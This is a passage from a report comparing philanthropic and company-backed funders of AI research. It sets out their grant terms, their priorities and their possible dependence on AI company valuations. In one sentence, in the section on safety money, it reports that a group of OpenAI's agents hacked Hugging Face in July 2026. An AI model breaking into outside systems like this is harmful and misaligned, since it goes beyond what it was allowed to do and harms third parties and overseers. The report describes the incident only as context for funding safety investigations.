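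The grants came 16 months after the launch and amount to 0.8% of the $400 million. That percentage excludes any spending by Current AI on staff and its own products, for which there is no public figure. Humanity AI took less than half as long to name its first pooled grantees and gave them more than twice as much.

"Scale is not always the measure," Bdeir said when asked whether $3.2 million could make much difference. "That is the Big Tech paradigm." She has a point about the individual projects. The grants average $800,000, more than most recipients got in Humanity AI's first round, and a language with almost no recorded speech may benefit a good deal from one modest dataset. But her answer does not explain why so little of the money had reached grantees, and Current AI will need scale to provide what she wants, a public alternative to commercial AI that anyone in the world can use for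 free.

Bdeir pointed out that developers have trained models on missionaries' Bible translations in some Indigenous languages before the communities had agreed. Current AI wants communities to help build the technology and keep their data local, but she admitted that none of the grantees has fully worked out who owns the data. That is a question for lawyers and anthropologists as much as engineers, and it may be the best opening for sociotechnical researchers in Current AI's existing work.

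### Can it be independent of Google and Salesforce?

Google's funding could compromise two parts of Current AI's work. Current AI wants to offer the public an alternative to Google's AI models, which are among the most widely used. It also plans to pay for audits, which might one day include audits of Google's products.

Bdeir replies that the backers are "not investors, they're funders", meaning that they do not expect a financial return. This removes one possible conflict, because nobody is pressing Current AI to make a profit. Google could still gain by influencing which projects go ahead, or grantees might criticise it less for fear of losing future support. Unless a licence forbids it, Google can also train its models on open datasets that Current AI funds, like anyone else, and it has far more computing power than most. If Tisné is right that good data is the scarce ingredient, opening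 up more of it will help the biggest companies too.

So far there is little sign that the money has made Current AI timid. Bdeir has said that large technology companies build multilingual models "to expand their market, regardless of consent or context". The Amazon project keeps data away from outside companies, and another of the first grants pays for audit tools. Support from France and the four philanthropic core partners also makes Current AI less likely to collapse if Google leaves, though outsiders can't be sure without knowing how much Google gives.

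None of the first projects clearly audits a Google product or campaigns for a law that Google opposes. A grant for either would better test whether company money influences the fund. Such grants could fail to appear even without a veto from Google. Governments, foundations and companies can agree on language datasets much more easily than on regulation, so staff who want to keep every backer happy may favour datasets without being told to. Company money is therefore a serious concern for accountability research, but a fairly weak one for most of what Current AI has done to date. Current AI could largely address the concern by publishing each company's contribution and barring company representatives from decisions about audits.

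Hugging Face and Sakana AI, two smaller companies that supported the launch, now work with Current AI on its products. Such overlap is normal in open-source software, where the same few organisations make many of the parts, but Current AI should say whether it pays the two companies.

### Prospects for researchers

Current AI's remit includes auditing and data governance. Partnership on AI welcomed the launch partly because it expected Current AI to foster "an AI accountability ecosystem". Mike Bracken, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, welcomed it for nearly the opposite reason, telling Computer Weekly that the world already had plenty of ethics committees and think tanks but had lacked a global public institution that makes things. So far, Current AI has mostly focused on making things, as Bracken wanted. A proposal to study consent in the collection of African speech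 data would probably interest it more than a paper on international AI treaties.

It is unclear whether researchers can apply to Current AI without an invitation. In May 2026 the commercial grants directory Granted AI could not find a direct link to a Current AI grant programme, though it listed universities, research institutes and civil society groups as eligible. By August it was telling applicants to start from an official opportunity page. A commercial directory is weak evidence either way, and it is also unclear how Current AI chose its first four grantees. Researchers can save time by asking its staff whether they accept proposals before writing one. Those working in lower-income countries could also approach the AI for Development Funders Collaborative, a group of donors that Current AI said at its launch it would work with closely.

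## How the terms differ from those of existential-risk funders

Existential-risk funders give much more to AI work than Humanity AI or Current AI, and they usually decide faster. Coefficient Giving, the largest, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about 70% of what Humanity AI's members have pledged over five years.

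The other funders are smaller. A digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai safety funder bulletin*, estimates that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, will direct $350 million to AI safety in 2026, up from $60 million in 2025. It projects $100 million from Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that also invests in companies, and about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Longview figure is uncertain because the compiler doubled Longview's apparent total for the first half of the year. Even if Longview directed nothing after June, the four funders' total for 2026 would still be about $1.3 billion, or 13 times Humanity AI's yearly average.

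Coefficient gives much of its money in very large grants for technical work. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. It approved $10 million for an institute meant to draw mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first discussing the idea. It is unclear how much of the $1 billion will go to governance, because Coefficient says the total covers technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training new people.

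### What they fund in governance, and who may apply

Coefficient's last open call for governance work closed on 25 January 2026. Anyone could apply from any country, including independent researchers, according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*. The call covered six subjects:

- technical tools for governance, such as model evaluations and ways to track computing power
- government policy
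- the policies of leading AI companies
- international governance
- law
- strategic analysis, including forecasts of how quickly AI will advance

Proposals also had to have "likely major relevance" to global catastrophic risks. A proposal to study a developer's liability when its model helps someone make a biological weapon could qualify, but one on liability for biased tenant-screening software almost certainly would not.

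Applicants spent about an hour on a first form and heard back within three weeks, usually within one. Those who got through spent another two to six hours on a full proposal. First grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year, and Coefficient preferred that smaller projects try other funders first. Although anyone could apply, it preferred researchers who worked at or with an established institution.

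Coefficient closed the call partly so that its staff could spend more time looking for gaps themselves. It expects to run more governance calls but has not decided when. For now, a governance researcher's chances there depend more on whether the staff already know their work, as they do with MacArthur's aligned grants. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* describes a newer call, but it is for people who want to start AI safety organisations.

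Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July 2026, came closer to the concerns of public-interest funders. It sought work on how AI might let a small group gain lasting control over everyone else. Its topics included mass surveillance, oversight of government AI and labor's falling share of income. Typical grants were $100,000 to $2 million a year, and applicants did not need charitable status. Individuals could apply separately for career funding, which might pay for a few months of independent study or release a professor from teaching.

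The two groups of funders have fewer subjects in common than it appears. Longview wanted applicants to focus on extreme concentration of power rather than "existing inequalities", and told them not to "fixate on AI at the capability level of mid-2026". Many sociotechnical researchers study existing systems because they need to observe people using them. Longview also capped universities' overhead charges at 10% of a project's direct costs, which some universities may be reluctant to accept.

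### Two calls of about $10 million

Humanity AI's open call closed on 21 October 2026. Two days later the Astralis Foundation closed a call of about the same size, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which it ran with Macroscopic Ventures. This second call was about how countries other than the US and China, such as France, Japan and Singapore, could help make the arrival of very powerful AI safe.

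| | Humanity AI | Astralis Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Stated problem | Communities have too little say in how AI is built, governed and used | The US and China dominate AI, and a fast transition could bring new weapons, unchecked power or human extinction |
| Eligible applicants | US-based organisations with 501(c)(3) status, or individuals applying through one | "Researchers, writers, builders and conveners" |
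| Grant size | $75,000 to $1 million | Mostly $100,000 to $2 million |
| Application effort | An online form, with questions published in advance and a tool for checking eligibility | Under an hour for the first stage, if the applicant already has a project idea |
| Decision time | No winners announced by early December 2026 | First reply within four weeks, final decision within eight |
| Exclusions | Projects mainly about AI literacy, promoting AI tools, or research alone | Work unrelated to middle powers, plus a list on the call's page |
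| Does pure research qualify? | No | Yes, if it bears on what middle powers can do |

The grant sizes overlap a good deal, but the funders differ more in who sets the priorities. Humanity AI named broad areas and wanted the people affected by AI to choose the goals. Astralis had already worked out much of its argument, which starts from the view that AI able to automate AI research will probably exist within a decade, and asked for projects that follow from that argument. A researcher who doubts the forecast could still apply, but would have to explain why the project matters anyway.

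### How two $300,000 projects would fare

Suppose a sociologist and a warehouse workers' union in Ohio want to study software that times workers' movements and flags slow workers. The union would choose the questions, its members would record what happens when the software flags them, and its negotiators would use the results to bargain over the software. The sociologist and the union ask for $300,000 over two years.

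This project suits Humanity AI very well. One of the call's examples is a worker coalition challenging AI surveillance, and the project's budget falls in the call's middle range. The union's tax status means it would probably need a university or charity as the lead applicant, and reviewers might then ask who was really in charge.

Astralis would almost certainly reject the project, which concerns American workers and software already in use and has no obvious connection to what middle powers can do about transformative AI. Moving the study to a German warehouse would suit Astralis's geographic focus but not its topic, and would make the project ineligible for Humanity AI. The project would have had a better chance under Longview's call, but only if the researchers could show how monitoring workers might help a small group take and keep power.

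Suppose a computer scientist and a lawyer want $300,000 to study how to verify an agreement between the US and China that limits the training of the most powerful AI models. Inspectors would need a way to check what a data centre's chips had been used for without learning company or military secrets. The two governments would also have to agree on who the inspectors would be and what would happen if a data centre's operator refused to let them in.

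The second project is close to what Astralis asked for, since the call names middle powers as possible "neutral parties for agreement verification". The researchers could strengthen it by asking whether both sides would accept inspectors from Switzerland or Singapore. A study of chip design alone would fit less well, though it might have suited Coefficient's earlier governance call.

Humanity AI would reject the verification study because the call left out security and no community leads the research. Adding a public panel would not help much if the researchers had already settled the question. The study would have a slightly better chance of funding from the members' own budgets, since MacArthur has paid for New America's dialogues on AI and geopolitics.

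### Does safety money depend on the companies it scrutinises?

Critics of existential-risk funding can point out that more and more of it may come from the success of AI companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said that new AI wealth could add around $40 billion a year to US giving if Anthropic and OpenAI went public and donors spent quickly (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). That figure covers every cause, from malaria to animal welfare, and nobody knows how much would go to AI safety.

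In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger based the forecast on perhaps $400 billion in new charitable assets and said that spending 10% of them a year was plausible. The political theorist Rob Reich replied that wealthy people have tended to give away only 1% to 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, the same assets would produce $6 billion a year. Berger stressed that the estimate depends on the valuations of two potentially volatile companies.

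Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic listed in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which made its seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares worth $112 billion. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Canelakes (2026) notes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the value of the giving depends on the share price. If the price halved, the founders' pledge would be worth $56 billion, and the founders could also change their minds.

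Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This is a fair warning about the future, but it overstates the present situation. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune comes from Facebook, have supplied most of the money Coefficient has ever given. Other donors provided just over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving, and some of them may have no links to AI companies. Macroscopic has a more direct link. It invested in Anthropic's first two major funding rounds, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, so some of the money behind the Astralis call may come from Anthropic's rise in value.

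Dependence could cause two problems. The first is a sudden loss of income. Coefficient is encouraging its grantees to grow now, partly so that they can use the large donations it expects, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. Organisations that hire in expectation of these donations could run short of money if they arrive late or are small. A serious AI accident might make this worse by cutting share prices just when governments wanted more safety research.

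The second problem is conflict of interest. A donor with Anthropic shares could lose money if a grantee persuaded Congress to restrict the company's models. Such donors may support strict rules anyway, and many probably joined Anthropic because they worried about AI. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether the shares affect which proposals these donors favor. Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

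The older foundations are less exposed to a fall in AI valuations. Ford and MacArthur built their endowments long before the current AI companies existed, and although they presumably hold some technology shares, a crash in Anthropic's value would not wipe out their budgets. Current AI, which also funds public-interest work, is less insulated because it takes money from Google and Salesforce.

Berger's best reply is what the money has bought. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to analyse the breach. One was Redwood Research, a technical lab that Coefficient had helped to start and had given $36 million in November 2025. Coefficient has since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Berger argues that governments move too slowly to build this expertise, that their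 AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that companies should not regulate themselves.

He is probably right that a lab like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy, and none of Humanity AI's first pooled grants was for technical investigations of this kind. The case is weaker evidence about conflicts of interest, because Redwood was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and received its grant a year before Anthropic's listing. A better test will come when donors who made their money at Anthropic fund an investigation of the company. Funders could make such conflicts easier to judge by publishing their holdings in AI companies, and donors could reduce them by selling their shares in a company before funding research on it.

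### The case against the public-interest funders

People who worry about AI catastrophes can reasonably complain that Humanity AI does little about them. Its open call left out security, and its first pooled grants went mainly to policy research, advocacy and public education. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, as Coefficient thinks possible, a three-year community project could finish too late to influence it.

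Independent researchers can also object that Humanity AI's call did not fund research-only projects. Existential-risk funders are more willing to fund such projects. The Long-Term Future Fund, for instance, makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, though the *ai safety funder bulletin* warns that the fund's money may currently be slow to arrive.

The public-interest funders reply that AI is already affecting people who have little say over it. Beth Goldberg, Humanity AI's executive director, described the call in its press release as an invitation to "the communities living with AI's consequences to set the agenda". On this view, funders should pay attention to a worker unfairly disciplined by an algorithm, whether or not her case bears on human extinction.

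Both sides also say that their own cause is neglected. Berger told Smith that Coefficient does not spend more on American democracy because that cause is less neglected than others. The public-interest side has the stronger case on grant money for AI research, since the four existential-risk funders described here are outspending Humanity AI by at least 13 to one. The existential-risk side has the stronger case on institutions, because unions, courts, regulators and civil rights groups also deal with present harms such as unfair dismissal and discrimination, while far fewer institutions work on preventing a loss of control over AI.

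The argument about control is harder for existential-risk funders to answer. Reich calls large-scale philanthropy "the direction of private assets toward public influence" and thinks it deserves scrutiny for that reason. Berger sees it as much like ordinary giving, in which people act on their own idea of a better world. That defence is reasonable for buying malaria nets but weaker when a few donors pay for much of the research on how governments should control AI. Humanity AI's insistence on community leadership is at least a partial response, although ten foundations still decide which communities get the money. Winning a say over a school's software also doesn't give a community any influence over which models the leading companies train.

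### Where the division blurs

Both groups of funders pay for journalism. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, is promising $10 million for newsrooms and other reporting projects by the end of 2027. Humanity AI and MacArthur have funded the Pulitzer Center's work with reporters who cover AI. An investigation of secret government contracts with AI companies could appeal to either group.

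Coefficient has also moved towards the concerns of public-interest funders. In 2026 it offered $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). Individuals, universities, nonprofits and some companies could apply from anywhere in the world. Deena Mousa, the programme officer who announced the call, wrote that Coefficient was unlikely to fund research without a clear path to impact.

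The clearest alliance is the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty. The institute is best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, while Project Liberty wants people to control their own data online. The steering committee includes the Omidyar Network, which co-chairs Humanity AI, and Mila, the Montreal research institute founded by Yoshua Bengio. Bengio advised on the Astralis call.

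The coalition wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", and one of its five areas of work is cooperation among middle powers. Members who fear for workers' rights and members who fear for human survival can agree that a handful of companies have too much power over AI. They may find it harder to agree on open-weight models. Humanity AI prioritizes these models, while many people concerned about catastrophe worry that nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. The coalition does not appear to offer research grants, so for now it is more useful to researchers for meeting allies than for funding.

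### The OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund

The People-First AI Fund's language is much like Humanity AI's. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* says that AI "should be shaped by the communities, educators, workers, patients, and families" it can help. But the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so how much it can give depends on the company's value even more directly than Coefficient's giving does.

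The two also pay for different things. The fund's 2026 round gave $50 million to 163 US nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each, for community services, arts and culture, and local journalism. Many recipients are exploring how to use AI in their own work. For example, a legal aid group in California is testing it for client intake, and a jazz workshop in Nashville wants to make its concert archive searchable. Humanity AI's call excluded projects that mainly promote AI tools.

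The OpenAI Foundation's terms are generous. Its grants are unrestricted and, as it points out, recipients can use any company's products or none. In the first round, nearly 3,000 organisations applied through the open call, and 208 of them (about 7%) shared $40.5 million. A local newsroom or legal aid charity may well find these grants easier to get than Humanity AI's. A scholar of AI governance would have trouble fitting any of the foundation's three priorities, and one who studies OpenAI would also have to consider how readers would view the grant.
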